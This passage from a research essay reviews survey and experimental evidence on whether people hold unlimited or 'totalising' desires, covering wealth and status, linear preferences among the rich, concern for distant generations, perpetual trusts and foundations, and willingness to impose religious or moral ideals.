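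In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno reanalysed the survey using all 11,865 participants, whereas Easterlin had used selected groups. They found that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants, and that a substantial share had none. Only about half said they wanted a lot of money, and about half wanted a job that paid much more than average.

A list of ten goods is a poor test of whether wants ever run out. Someone who owns nine of them can report wanting at most one more, even if he also wants something that isn't listed, such as a yacht. Reviewers raised a similar objection when Bain and Bongiorno tried to publish their analysis. Bain replies that the objection applies just as much to Easterlin's work, which is true but doesn't make the list a better test. The questions about money are more informative because money can buy things that aren't on the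 list.

The share of Americans who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so the number of people who want a lot of money is not fixed. Economists may disagree with Bain less than the textbooks suggest. An economics journal editor who rejected the analysis told Bain that very few economists seriously believe people can never have enough.

### Whether having more means wanting more

People might also raise their limit once they reach it. For *The more you have, the more you want?* (2020), which Wang summarises for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, the psychologists Zhechen Wang, Jolanda Jetten and Niklas Steffens asked more than 1,000 Americans how much they agreed with statements such as "I want to have lots of money". People with higher incomes and people of higher social class agreed more strongly. The same pattern appeared in the World Values Survey, among more than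 150,000 people in 78 countries and regions.

This could mean that people who want money are more likely to get it. Wang and his colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which they asked participants to imagine starting a new life in Bimboola, a fictitious society. They randomly assigned participants to be wealthy or less wealthy, and asked them to choose a house, a car and a holiday. The wealthy group chose from mansions, sports cars and trips such as a two-week skiing holiday in Switzerland. The others chose from shabby houses, old cars and outings such as half a day of window-shopping.

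Afterwards, the wealthy group expressed a stronger desire for wealth. They also agreed more strongly that their wealth defined who they were, and Wang thinks this explains the effect. A person whose self-respect depends on being rich has a reason to keep getting richer. But participants had just chosen among mansions, so the experiment may have made them think about luxury without changing what they would want after years of being rich.

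In the lottery study, social class made no meaningful difference to how much money people wanted. Both results can be right, because one person can want money more strongly than another without wanting a larger amount. A banker may want her next million more strongly than a cleaner wants his first, yet both might stop at ten million. A news release from the University of Queensland (2019) quotes Wang on "the insatiable desire among the rich to amass more", but neither the agreement statements nor the Bimboola experiments measured how much people would consider enough.

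If wealth strengthens the desire for wealth, though, the lottery study understates what people would want once they were rich. Someone who thinks $10 million would complete his life might, after winning it, decide he needed $20 million. Inequality may have a similar effect. Wang, Jetten and Steffens (2022), in *Restless in an Unequal World*, combined correlational evidence with experiments on 321 and 596 people, and concluded that economic inequality increases the desire for both wealth and status. A future with a few enormous fortunes could therefore contain more people who want great wealth and status than the world does now.

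### Status

The desire for status may be more widespread than the desire for a fortune. In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed research from psychology, economics and other fields. They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person receives from others. They found that people's happiness, self-esteem and health seem to depend on their status, and that status matters to people of different cultures, ages, genders and personalities.

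Status in this sense is different from power. A surgeon has status if her colleagues seek her advice and usually follow it. A supervisor who can dismiss people has power, even if he got his job through his family and none of them respects him. Anderson and colleagues add that few scholars, if any, have claimed that humans have a fundamental need to gain influence through fear. So everyone could want status even if very few people wanted to rule anyone.

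People also have status only within a particular group. A person can have high status at work and low status in her family, and engineers will not think more of a colleague because he runs fast. Most people probably care much more about the respect of colleagues and neighbours than about the opinion of strangers, let alone strangers who will live in a thousand years.

The desire for status can still be hard to satisfy, because people seem to want more of it than others have. In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) gave 226 students invented ratings of their status in a group. They told each student that he or she had scored 4 or 6 out of 7, and that the others had averaged 4 or 6. Students who scored 6 felt better if the others averaged 4 than if the others also averaged 6, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students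 felt no better when both scores were 6 than when both were 4.

Anderson and Hildreth also asked 715 people online to choose between two groups. In one version, a participant could have a status of 5 in a group where the others averaged 6, or 4.5 in a group where the others averaged 4. Participants generally preferred to rank above others, even when this meant lower status for everyone.

Not everyone in a group can have more status than the rest, but a person can satisfy the desire for status by ranking first in a small group, and people can belong to different groups that admire different things. The desire becomes unlimited when rivals keep trying to outdo each other. For example, Forethought imagines someone who wants to own more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival, and both might go on building them forever.

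### Why unlimited wants can stay hidden

A weak but unlimited want may have no effect on what a person does until they are very rich. Suppose a woman divides her wealth, W, between her own consumption, c, and a cause, a, so that c + a = W. Her satisfaction is

ln(c) + 0.000001a

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm means that each doubling of her consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, so an extra dollar matters less to her as she consumes more. Her preference for the cause is linear. Each dollar she gives adds one-millionth of a unit of satisfaction, no matter how much she has already given.

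An extra dollar of consumption adds about 1/c. If she consumes $100,000, this is 0.00001, ten times what she would get from giving the dollar to the cause, so she spends everything on herself. Once she consumes $1 million, an extra dollar is worth the same to her either way, so she gives away everything above that amount.

| Wealth | Own consumption | Given to the cause | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
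| $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $1 million | $1 million | $0 | 0% |
| $2 million | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| $10 million | $1 million | $9 million | 90% |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $999 million | 99.9% |

Her values are the same in every row. With $100,000 she behaves like someone who doesn't care about the cause at all, and with $1 billion she gives it nearly everything. The weaker her preference, the richer she has to be before she starts giving. If each dollar given added only a billionth of a unit, she would spend her first $1 billion on herself, and only billionaires would ever act on a preference like hers.

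A footnote in Forethought's essay describes a function of this kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse use it to argue that people with even a weak preference for promoting the good would devote almost all their resources to it if they were rich enough. They think advanced AI could make the people who decide how society develops millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. If the woman with $100,000 became a million times richer, she would have $100 billion and give away 99.999% of it.

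The same mathematics applies to selfish preferences. Forethought gives the example of someone who thinks 2,000 identical, blissful copies of himself would be twice as good as 1,000. The collector of galaxies and the man with the shrines also have preferences of this form, and so might someone committed to an ideology. The argument therefore implies only that very rich people will spend most of their resources on whichever of their preferences has returns that diminish most slowly.

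One of these preferences could be for control over other people. If wealth can buy such control, someone with a weak linear preference for it might live like their neighbours on an ordinary income but spend nearly all of a vast fortune on ruling others. Other people couldn't predict this from how that person lived on an ordinary income.

The lottery study partly avoids this problem because participants did not have to give up consumption for a larger prize. The woman in the example would choose $100 billion, even if she now gives nothing to her cause. Most participants chose far less, which suggests that they have no linear preference that money could satisfy. But they may have chosen less because they had never considered what they could do with so much money, such as buying galaxies.

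Actual charitable giving doesn't fit the example well either. The woman gives nothing until her consumption reaches $1 million, and then gives away every further dollar. Many people give a little on a modest income, and many very rich people give only a small part of what they could. This looks more like a satiable wish to help, or to feel helpful, than a linear preference.

### What billionaires do with their money

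Hidden linear preferences should be easiest to find among billionaires. Forethought puts billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion and assumes a 5% annual return after inflation, or $800 billion a year in income. They give away around $50 billion a year, about 6% of that income. Among people in general, the share of income given to charity barely rises with wealth, and within rich countries it may fall.

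The giving figure is a rough estimate. According to another footnote in Forethought's essay, people with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of this group's wealth, so they gave between $40 billion and $50 billion if their giving was proportional to their wealth. They may have been more or less generous than the rest of the group.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, and that giving may make up 20–50% of what they spend. This makes them look much more generous, but it's unclear what the reinvested money is for. Some billionaires may want to keep control of a company or leave a fortune to their children. Someone with a linear preference who does not discount the future might also wait to spend, because a fortune that grows by 5% a year doubles in about 14 years and could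 then pay for twice as much.

A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* says that giving has stayed at perhaps 1% or 1.5% a year, even among the wealthy. If this is a share of wealth, billionaires who gave at that rate would give $160–240 billion a year, only 20–30% of the income that Forethought assumes.

The figure could also change soon. The Center for Global Development reports an estimate that the AI boom will lead to between $37 billion and $100 billion a year in intended giving. If people carried out these intentions and other donors gave as before, annual giving would rise by up to twice what Forethought thinks all billionaires give now.

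By any of these figures, few billionaires behave like the woman in the example, who would give away 99.9% of $1 billion. They may have weaker linear preferences than she does, linear preferences for something other than charity, or no linear preferences at all. We can't tell from the giving figures whether a billionaire has no use for more money or is saving for something enormous.

### Whether unlimited wants will spread

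MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough guess is that, when people come to bargain over the resources of the future, altruists will be about ten times as common among people with approximately linear preferences as among people overall. If one person in 1,000 were altruistic, for example, about one in 100 of those with linear preferences would be. If every altruist had linear preferences, then however common altruists were, people with linear preferences would make up about a tenth of everyone, or some 800 million people in a population of today's size.

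This ratio is a guess that isn't based on a survey, and there is no estimate of N or of how many people want control. The ratio cannot hold if more than a tenth of people are altruistic, because altruists would then make up more than 100% of the people with linear preferences.

They expect linear preferences to become more common, partly because people will be wealthier, as in the spending example, and partly because AI will help people reflect. Some people might conclude that a good life matters equally whenever it is lived, and that twice as many good lives are twice as good.

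But MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would want to follow such reflection wherever it led. They suspect that many would find the idea confusing, expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or see the person they would become as alien. They say that people today like a number of things, including their own power, and want more of them. If that continues, wealth may spread unlimited wants more than reflection does.

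Patient people could also come to own a larger share of the world's wealth without persuading anyone to share their values. Suppose a group that holds a thousandth of all wealth reinvests everything at 5% a year, while everyone else spends their returns. The group would own about 12% of all wealth after 100 years and about 95% after 200. Forethought notes that these savers could be altruistic, selfish or devoted to a mistaken ideology, and that people may make the most important decisions long before such a group owns most of the wealth.

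There is also reason to expect private consumption to absorb most future wealth. American households spend most of their money on housing, transport and other things for themselves and their families, and only about 3% on gifts and charity. People in rich countries are many times richer than their ancestors, but it isn't clear that they give away a larger share of their income. If AI makes them richer still and does what they ask, they may mostly ask for more of what they already buy. They would also rather pay for an AI that works for them than one that works for humanity.

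The spending example weakens the argument from history. A family whose income has risen from $2,000 to $80,000 over two centuries may still be far below the point at which a weak linear preference would affect its behavior. Billionaires' modest giving is better evidence for the prediction, because they passed $1 million long ago.

The disagreement is largely about whether people can run out of things to buy for themselves. Today a billionaire has trouble spending his whole income on himself. If technology let him buy a much longer life, copies of himself or a private world built to his taste, he might never reach the point where another dollar did more for a cause than for him.

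People who spent everything on themselves would have little reason to care how the rest of civilisation lived, as long as there was enough for everyone. But unlimited private consumption needs unlimited resources, and other people will want some of them. A collector who wanted every galaxy would eventually meet owners who refused to sell. He might then want power over them, even if he had never been interested in ruling.

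## Caring about the distant future

A totalising desire has no end date, so anyone who has one must want something to be true of civilisation long after their own death. A desire can have no upper limit and still not extend past the person's lifetime. For example, someone who would spend any amount of money to live longer may not care what happens after they die.

People can care about the distant future without wanting to control it. Suppose three people think about a forest as it will be in 500 years. A walker hopes it will still be there, and a donor hopes it will still carry his name. Only the owner wants to control its future, by deciding now who may cut the trees and making that decision impossible for anyone to change.

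### How far ahead people look

*Cognitive representations of the future* (Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad, 2006) surveyed 572 people from 24 countries online. When respondents heard the word "future", they thought of a time 15 years away on average, with a median of 10 years. They could imagine the future only about 15 to 20 years ahead. About 45% believed humankind would become extinct.

*Thinking About the Future* (Tonn and Conrad 2007) describes the same survey in more detail. Respondents rated how often they thought about their own future lives at seven distances, from one day to more than 20 years ahead. They also rated how clearly they could imagine the future over ten periods, from the coming year to more than 1,000 years ahead. Both ratings fell steadily with distance, and respondents could clearly picture only the next two to five years. But when asked how actively humanity should plan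 for each of the ten periods, they supported active planning for most of them, out to more than 100 years.

People can therefore approve of planning for a time they cannot picture. Wanting to decide what happens then is harder, because it requires at least a rough idea of what should happen. Few people seem to have formed such an idea themselves, though a religion or ideology may give them one.

Tonn and his colleagues found respondents by emailing their contacts and asking them to pass the survey on. Three-quarters of the sample were American and nearly 45% had a postgraduate degree, so the figures don't show how far ahead any wider population looks. A larger 2017 survey by the Institute for the Future, *The American Future Gap Survey*, asked more than 2,800 American adults how often they thought about the future. It found that 27% rarely or never thought about their lives five years ahead,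 rising to 53% for 30 years ahead. These questions were about people's own lives, which many older respondents will have expected to end within 30 years, so the answers don't show how often people think about the future of their country or their faith.

### Patience with money

Economists usually study attitudes to time by asking people to choose between a sum of money now and a larger sum later. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured patience this way, among other traits, in representative samples totalling 80,000 people from 76 countries, which contain about 90% of the world's population. Patience varied a good deal between countries but even more within them. They also found that the preferences they measured were related to how people save.

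The survey is probably the best evidence on patience around the world, but it is very weak evidence of how much people care about the distant future. A woman who has no preference between $100 today and $110 in a year discounts money by 10% a year. If she discounted people's lives at the same rate, she would value one life today as much as almost 14,000 lives a century from now. Over 1,000 years, that number would have 42 digits.

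Hardly anyone who takes the $100 believes that a stranger's suffering matters less because it happens later. A person may take it because they need the money for rent, doubt that the later payment will arrive, or expect to earn more than 10% by investing. None of these reasons justifies that belief. Both payments also go to the same person, so the choice can't show how they weigh their own interests against other people's.

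Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) asked 542 Americans how much they cared about generations living between 1,000 and a million years from now, and how much they considered the later consequences of their own actions. Patient people, who gave later consequences more thought, cared only slightly more about those generations. The correlation was 0.23, so either attitude accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Concern for distant generations was even less related to how close people felt to their future selves, with a correlation of 0.10.

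### Concern for distant generations

When researchers ask directly about distant generations, people express far more concern than their time horizons would suggest. *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2026) asked 499 Americans how much moral concern, if any, the present generation and each of the next 50 deserved, with each generation covering 25 years. On average, their concern reached zero after 28 generations, or about 700 years. They also thought that society should consider about 17 future generations when making collective decisions, and that elected officials should consider about 16 when making laws.

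Few respondents gave answers close to the average of 28. Answers could range only from 0 to 50, and their standard deviation was 21, close to the maximum of about 25 possible with that average. Many people must therefore have stopped caring within a few generations, while many others still cared at or near the end of the list. Some of these others might have kept caring indefinitely if the list had been longer.

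The length of the list may also have influenced the answers. *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) asked about 600 Americans a similar question about collective decisions but let them type any number. The average was about 11 generations instead of 17. Even this may be too high, because the question began with a statement that most people share an obligation to protect the world for future generations. A few very large answers also raised the average. The typical answer may have been close to seven generations, which is how far ahead decisions should look according to a principle often attributed to the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois.

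Most people care less about future generations the further away in time they are. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Caring for present and future generations alike*, looked for people whose concern does not fade. They were studying longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the welfare of future generations, however distant. Respondents rated seven statements from 0 to 100, once each for 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years in the future. The researchers counted people as longtermists if they scored at least 75 for the nearest date and no lower for the later ones. According to earlier research with this scale, 23.5% of Americans qualify. Syropoulos and colleagues put the share at about 20% in the eight studies of 2025, which used a similar method and had 6,866 participants.

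These shares depend heavily on the method. One of the later studies used its sample's average score for the nearest date as the cut-off, so a more concerned population would have faced a higher cut-off. People also agree readily with kind statements about the future when they have nothing to compare them with. In a study of 903 people, those who first saw the statements applied to 10,000 years from now agreed with them about as strongly as those who first saw them applied to 100 years from now (6.05 and 6.10 on a seven-point scale). Concern was lower for later generations only when the same people rated several dates.

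Syropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that fewer people might score highly if the statements made them choose between present and future welfare. Another of their measures gives some idea of this. They asked 693 participants to place people living at various dates into four zones, scored from 0 (outside the boundary of moral concern) to 3 (the inner circle).

| Years from now | Longtermists | Other respondents |
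|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 1.35 | 0.59 |

The longtermists' concern was greater and faded less, but on average they still placed people of the far future between the fringes of concern (1) and the outer circle (2). In a separate study, they gave slightly less moral worth to people and other living things 10,000 years from now than to those alive today. In another, longtermists averaged 59 out of 100 on how obliged they felt to help future generations even at some sacrifice, while everyone else averaged 31.

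*Older people may place less moral value on the far future* reports a survey in which respondents had to weigh future lives against present ones. About 7% of respondents under 35, and about 26% of those aged 35 or over, gave future people at least equal weight, saying that improving 1,000 or fewer future lives would match improving 1,000 present ones. But older respondents were also more likely to put people alive now first, which conflicts with this result, so some people may have misunderstood the question.

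Between one in 14 and one in four people therefore seem to care strongly about the distant future, at least among Americans who take online surveys. Most of the others extend some concern several generations ahead. Americans also underestimate how much other people care. Two of the researchers wrote in The Conversation (2026) that Americans guessed other people's concern would end after about 21 generations, which was seven too few. They add that people rarely express this concern in conversation or politics, so public silence about the distant future is weak evidence that people don't care about it.

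### Wanting to be remembered

The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson called the wish to provide for and guide the next generation "generativity". In 1992, Dan McAdams and Ed de St. Aubin published the Loyola Generativity Scale, a questionnaire to measure it. Its 20 statements cover passing on knowledge, taking responsibility for others and making a lasting contribution. People who agree with more of the statements score higher, but the scale has no cutoff for deciding who has the wish.

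Most of the statements are about people the respondent could meet, such as pupils, children and neighbours. A grandfather who teaches carpentry and coaches a football team could get a very high score without having any view about what happens after his grandchildren die. McAdams and de St. Aubin also thought generativity came from both a need to be needed and a desire for a kind of immortality through one's work. The scale combines the two, so a high score may reflect care for others, a wish to be remembered or both.

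Kimberly Wade-Benzoni, who studies decisions that affect later generations, tested the second motive with colleagues in *It's Only a Matter of Time* (2012). Participants divided resources between people in the present and people in the future, and those who had first been reminded of death were more generous to future people than those who had not. The researchers attributed this to the wish for a legacy, because people who remember that they will die can comfort themselves by helping someone who will outlive them.

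Someone can leave a legacy by giving money away. Once the money has reached its intended recipients, he has his legacy, whatever they do with it. This wish is much more modest than a totalising desire, and limited remembrance might satisfy it. But Wade-Benzoni's experiments don't show how long people want their legacy to last, and someone who wanted to be remembered for ever might be harder to satisfy.

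People who want a legacy also tend to care about future generations. In the sample of 542 Americans, the correlation between the two was 0.36, stronger than the correlation between caring about future generations and considering future consequences. It is still weak enough that many people must want a legacy without caring much about future generations, or the reverse.

### Property after death

Wills and trusts are better evidence of a wish to decide the future, because they show what people do with their own money. An heir who inherits a house through a simple will can sell it the next day. A trust lets the owner keep some control by transferring property to a trustee, who manages it for other people according to the owner's instructions. The owner might, for example, provide an income for his descendants but forbid them to sell the family's land.

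English law and the legal systems that grew out of it long limited such arrangements through the rule against perpetuities. In outline, the rule requires that the property's eventual owner be settled no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the trust began. Suppose a woman creates a trust in 2026, and the youngest person it names is her newborn grandson. If he dies in 2116, aged 90, the limit falls in 2137, so she can control the property for at most 111 years.

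Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2006), in *Perpetuities or Taxes?*, write that the rule against perpetuities is meant to keep property available for sale and to limit control by the dead. They quote the nineteenth-century lawyer Arthur Hobhouse, who thought an owner could be trusted to judge what was best for people he knew and saw. Hobhouse thought the owner's affection did not extend to later generations, and that events would defeat his judgement about them.

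Like the foragers' customs against bullies, the rule would hardly have been needed if nobody had tried to do what it forbids. English landowners had earlier bound their heirs with devices such as the entail, which kept an estate in the family line. They evidently wanted to control the future of their own estates, but had no plan for other people's estates.

Changes in American state law later provided something close to a test of how many owners still want permanent control. By the end of 2005, 21 states had abolished the rule for trusts, and *Perpetuities, Taxes, and Asset Protection*, a later summary by Sitkoff, puts the number at nearly half of all states. An owner doesn't have to live in a state to create a trust there, so if many rich people wanted permanent control, money should have flowed to the states that allowed it.

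Abolishing the rule against perpetuities drew trust money into a state. *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach, 2005) compared states before and after abolition, using the annual reports that banks and other institutional trustees file with federal authorities, and allowed for other changes in the law and the economy. On average, abolition raised a state's trust assets by about $6 billion, or 20%, and the size of its average trust account by about $200,000. Seventeen states had abolished the rule in the period studied, so about $100 billion had moved by 2003, roughly a tenth of all the trust assets in the reports.

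But the owners also had a tax reason to move. In 1986, Congress introduced a tax on wealth that skips a generation, but exempted a limited amount. By 2005, an owner could pass on $1 million during life, or $1.5 million at death, without paying federal tax on the transfer. If he put the money in a trust, his descendants could benefit from it without further tax on each transfer for as long as the trust lasted, which could be for ever in a state without the rule.

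Idaho, South Dakota and Wisconsin had abolished the rule before the tax existed, so owners who wanted lasting control for its own sake could already have set up perpetual trusts there. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found no evidence that abolition had brought these states any extra trust business before the tax. They conclude that the tax caused the rise of the perpetual trust.

States that taxed the income of trusts from out of state also gained no visible trust business by abolishing the rule. This fits the tax explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the timing, because several other states allowed perpetual trusts and did not tax them. Even someone who cared only about control had no reason to pay the tax.

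The law professor Joshua Tate disagrees. He believes that people create perpetual trusts to keep control forever, regardless of taxes, and warns that making old trusts easier to change would often defeat their creators' intentions. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff accept that some owners may want such control. They also expect that some demand for perpetual trusts would remain if the taxes disappeared, because lawyers now have standard forms and clients have heard of the other benefits.

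Their test is also limited because it relies on only three states, the early data are limited, and an owner in New York in 1975 may never have heard that Wisconsin allowed perpetual trusts. The absence of demand before 1986 shows that few people wanted permanent control enough to look for it, but not how many would have accepted it if a lawyer had offered it.

The tax motive is also strange, because the owner himself gains nothing from making the trust perpetual. As Sitkoff and Schanzenbach point out, the extra benefit goes to remote descendants he will never know. If a grandchild is alive when the trust begins, the first generation to gain may be the owner's great-great-grandchildren, who share about 6% of his genes. Owners who saved tax on their behalf either cared about them a little or followed advice that cost almost nothing. Either way, they need not have wanted to tell those descendants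 how to live.

There are few such owners in any case. If the trusts holding the $100 billion were of average size, about $1 million each, there were around 100,000 of them, or one for every 2,000 American adults. They were probably larger than average, and so fewer, but the reports leave out trusts managed by relatives or friends. Each trust controls only one family's money, so its scope is far narrower than that of a totalising desire.

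### Foundations without an end date

Charitable trusts are exempt from the rule against perpetuities, so a donor can devote a fortune to a purpose forever without moving it to another state. Tax explains this choice less well, because an American donor gets the same deduction whether the foundation will close in 20 years or never. Perpetual foundations are therefore the best evidence that some people do try to direct the distant future.

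How much donors control the later use of their money depends on the instructions they leave. John D. Rockefeller's foundation, chartered in 1913, exists to promote the well-being of mankind throughout the world. Rockefeller secured a lasting institution with his name on it, but its trustees can spend the money on almost anything that might do good.

Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left most of his fortune to found a school for poor, white, fatherless boys and banned clergymen from its grounds. His racial restriction lasted more than a century, until federal courts overruled it in 1968. Courts can also redirect a charitable trust when its original purpose becomes impossible or impractical, so a donor who wants to decide something permanently depends on later people who may disagree with him.

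Other donors chose an end date. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young tradesmen for 200 years. After that, the money was to go to the cities and their states, and he wrote that he did not presume to carry his views any further. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, opposed permanent endowments and required his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. In 2025, Bill Gates announced that his foundation would close in 2045.

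Franklin, for example, planned far ahead without a totalising desire. His plan covered two cities, served people he would never meet, and ended by handing the decision to them. Even a founder who sets no end date may just be following custom or want to keep the family's name in use. Counting perpetual foundations would therefore overstate how many founders want permanent control.

### How many of those who care want to decide

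In the surveys of concern, the closest thing to a question about control is one of the seven statements that Syropoulos and colleagues used: that "we" are able to steer the long-term future in a better direction. People who care about distant generations generally agree with it. But the statement is about what "we" can do, and a person can agree while thinking only of cleaner energy or fewer nuclear weapons. Answers to it also correlated so strongly with answers to the other six that all seven seem to measure a single attitude, so the statement doesn't identify a separate group who would like to take charge.

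Participants in the same research also answered a questionnaire on harming some people for the greater good, which is more relevant to whether they would overrule others. It includes a statement in favour of temporary political oppression if nothing else could make people happy. Someone who wanted to force an ideal on the future would probably agree with it. Concern for future generations had almost no correlation with these answers (0.01), so people who care about the distant future seem no readier than anyone else to hurt people for its sake.

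People who cared more about how they would be remembered were somewhat more willing to accept such harm when the researchers held other attitudes to the future constant. The relationship was weak, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. If the relationship is real, a donor who wants a forest to carry his name may be a little more dangerous than a walker who wants the forest to survive.

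The policies that people support also suggest a wish to protect future generations more than to rule them. In eight studies with 6,464 participants, Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025) found broad support among both Democrats and Republicans for institutions that would represent future generations in politics and protect them. Such institutions restrict people alive now on behalf of people not yet born. Someone who claimed to know what future people would want could misuse them, but supporting these institutions is not evidence of wanting to rule future generations.

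These surveys cannot set an upper limit on how many people want control. A king who wanted his dynasty to reign forever but was indifferent to his subjects' happiness would score low on every measure of concern and still meet the duration condition.

Very few people who care about the distant future have shown any wish to control it. Suppose a fifth of American adults have a strong and lasting concern for it. Even if everyone who created a perpetual trust belonged to that group and wanted control rather than lower taxes, they would make up only about one in 400 of its members. But this comparison counts only people wealthy enough to create such a trust. The rest may never have had a way to act on such a wish, and people without wealth can still want a final religious or political order.

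## Wanting everyone to live by one ideal

A nun who has never wanted to give anyone orders may still want the whole world to share her faith forever. A party worker may want every country to become communist but be happy to let others govern. Like the missionary who would use force, both might have a totalising desire without wanting personal power. If people like them are common, totalising desires may be common too.

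Wanting everyone to live by one ideal is a more serious challenge to the claim that totalising desires are rare than wanting power or money is. More than four billion people follow Christianity or Islam, which are both meant to be true for everyone, as are many secular moral views. Whether people with such beliefs have a totalising desire depends on what they want to do about them.

### Four attitudes to an ideal

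A vegetarian may believe that eating meat is wrong for everyone, in every country and century, and do nothing about it. She may also hope that everyone will come to agree, and hand out leaflets. She goes further if she would ban meat where most people want to eat it, and further still if she wants to stop any later generation from lifting the ban.

Her belief alone is not a desire, so it can't be a totalising desire. Her hope may cover the whole world and have no end date, but it isn't exclusive, because she wants people to change their minds and would not overrule them. If she would impose a ban, she wants to overrule them, though she may accept that the next parliament can repeal it. She comes close to meeting all four conditions only if she wants a worldwide, compulsory and permanent ban and would never feel it was secure enough.

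Even then, she would let people decide most things for themselves, including their religion, work and government, as long as they didn't eat meat. Many common moral views are similar. Most people today would probably want slavery banned everywhere and forever, and would use force against a slave owner. If that counted as a totalising desire, nearly everyone would have one. It makes more sense to keep the term for ideals that cover the whole of how people live, such as a complete religious law or a political order that assigns each race a place. The boundary is not sharp, because every new prohibition leaves people less to decide for themselves.

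People can also hold one of these attitudes without the others. Judaism teaches that there is one God for everyone, but rabbis have traditionally discouraged converts. A king may impose a religion he doesn't believe in to keep his subjects obedient. So more people could be willing to impose a universal ideal than believe in one, although most people who would impose an ideal presumably believe in it.

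### Believing that an ideal is true for everyone

The World Values Survey (2024) includes the statement "The only acceptable religion is my religion," which comes close to the first attitude. The table shows how many people agreed in interviews held in six countries between 2017 and 2021. The figures are raw counts, not adjusted to match each country's population.

| Country | Strongly agree | Agree | Total |
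|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 61% | 30% | 90% |
| Ecuador | 19% | 26% | 46% |
| Ukraine | 9% | 22% | 31% |
| Chile | 4% | 17% | 21% |
| Australia | 4% | 7% | 11% |
| Germany | 4% | 6% | 10% |

The share in Morocco is nine times the share in Germany, so no single figure could describe humanity. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by David Althaus and co-authors, cites the same survey's figures for Pakistan (over 90%) and Iran (over 50%). Many people in these countries think their own religion has a special claim to be right, so if totalising desires are rare there, it must be for some other reason.

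The statement is ambiguous, though. Some people may have meant that no other religion was acceptable for them personally, and others that nobody should follow any other religion. In Ukraine, a fifth of respondents said they didn't know.

Secular convictions can be just as universal. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on attitudes that people see as matters of right and wrong. Researchers measure moral conviction with questions such as how far someone's feelings about an issue are connected to their core moral beliefs, so respondents decide for themselves what is moral. Two people may both oppose abortion, one on principle and the other only because her church teaches it.

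The more strongly people moralise a view, the more they see it as an objective fact and as true in all times, places and cultures. Across 21 issues, including gun control and capital punishment, moral conviction had a correlation of 0.50 with seeing the view as objective and 0.44 with seeing it as universal. These correlations don't measure how many people see their views this way, but the issues are ordinary political ones, so the number is unlikely to be small.

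However, the researchers asked about one issue at a time, and even a dozen convictions about single issues don't amount to a plan for civilisation. For example, someone can be certain that capital punishment is wrong everywhere and have no opinion about how Peruvians should organise their schools.

There seem to be no comparable international figures on how many people hope everyone will adopt their ideal. Surveys usually measure what people believe and what they want the law to do, without measuring this hope.

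### Being willing to impose it

The best figures on making religion binding come from the Pew Research Center. Silver, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Levels of Religious Nationalism Around the World*, surveyed nearly 55,000 people and could compare 35 countries. They counted people as religious nationalists if they belonged to their country's historically predominant religion and took a strongly religious position on all four of these points:

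- Belonging to that religion is very important for truly belonging to the nation.
- It is very important that the national leader shares their religious beliefs.
- The religion's sacred text should have at least a fair amount of influence on the law.
- The text should prevail when it conflicts with the will of the people.

The fourth point is close to the exclusivity condition, because anyone who agrees with it would overrule a majority.

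Fewer than 1% of adults in Germany and Sweden took all four positions, compared with 3% in Canada, 6% in the United States, 13% in Brazil and 17% in Peru. The highest shares were 45% in Bangladesh and 46% in Indonesia. In the table above, the share falls steeply between belief and law in Chile (from 21% to 6%) and Germany (from 10% to under 1%). The surveys took place several years apart and asked different people, but that is unlikely to explain such large falls.

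Several American surveys also suggest that more people like the idea of a Christian nation than want laws to create one. In 2022, 45% of Americans told Pew that the country should be a "Christian nation". In 2024, only 13% said the federal government should declare Christianity the official religion. Just over half of the 6% who were religious nationalists wanted such a declaration, or about 3% of all adults.

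In Indonesia and Bangladesh, by contrast, nearly half of adults would let scripture overrule the majority. This is by far the largest group in any of these surveys who would impose an ideal on people who disagree, and it shows that such people are not rare. But the questions were about the respondent's own country. An Indonesian who wants the Quran to shape Indonesian law may not care about Brazilian law. Two of the index's four points tie the religion to a particular nation, so the index may favour people who want their ideal to apply only in their own country. It also leaves out people who want a secular ideal to prevail, and members of minority religions.

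Althaus and his co-authors used Pew surveys to estimate that around 350 million Muslims (about 18% of the world's Muslims) support the death penalty for leaving Islam, and that around 150 million (about 8%) think suicide bombing in defence of Islam is sometimes or often justified. They also estimate that roughly 15% of Africa's Christians think violence against civilians in defence of Christianity is sometimes or often justified. The surveys are more than ten years old, and people who would use violence to defend their religion would not necessarily use it to spread their religion.

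Moral conviction makes people less willing to compromise, whether or not they are religious. Skitka and colleagues describe bargaining games based on political issues, in which people with strong moral convictions took tougher positions when they thought the other player disagreed with them. In another experiment, participants who were sure that a defendant was guilty thought his death was equally fair whether he was executed after a trial or killed by a vigilante before it. Skitka and colleagues conclude that people will tolerate nearly any means, including lying and violence, to achieve a result they think is morally right.

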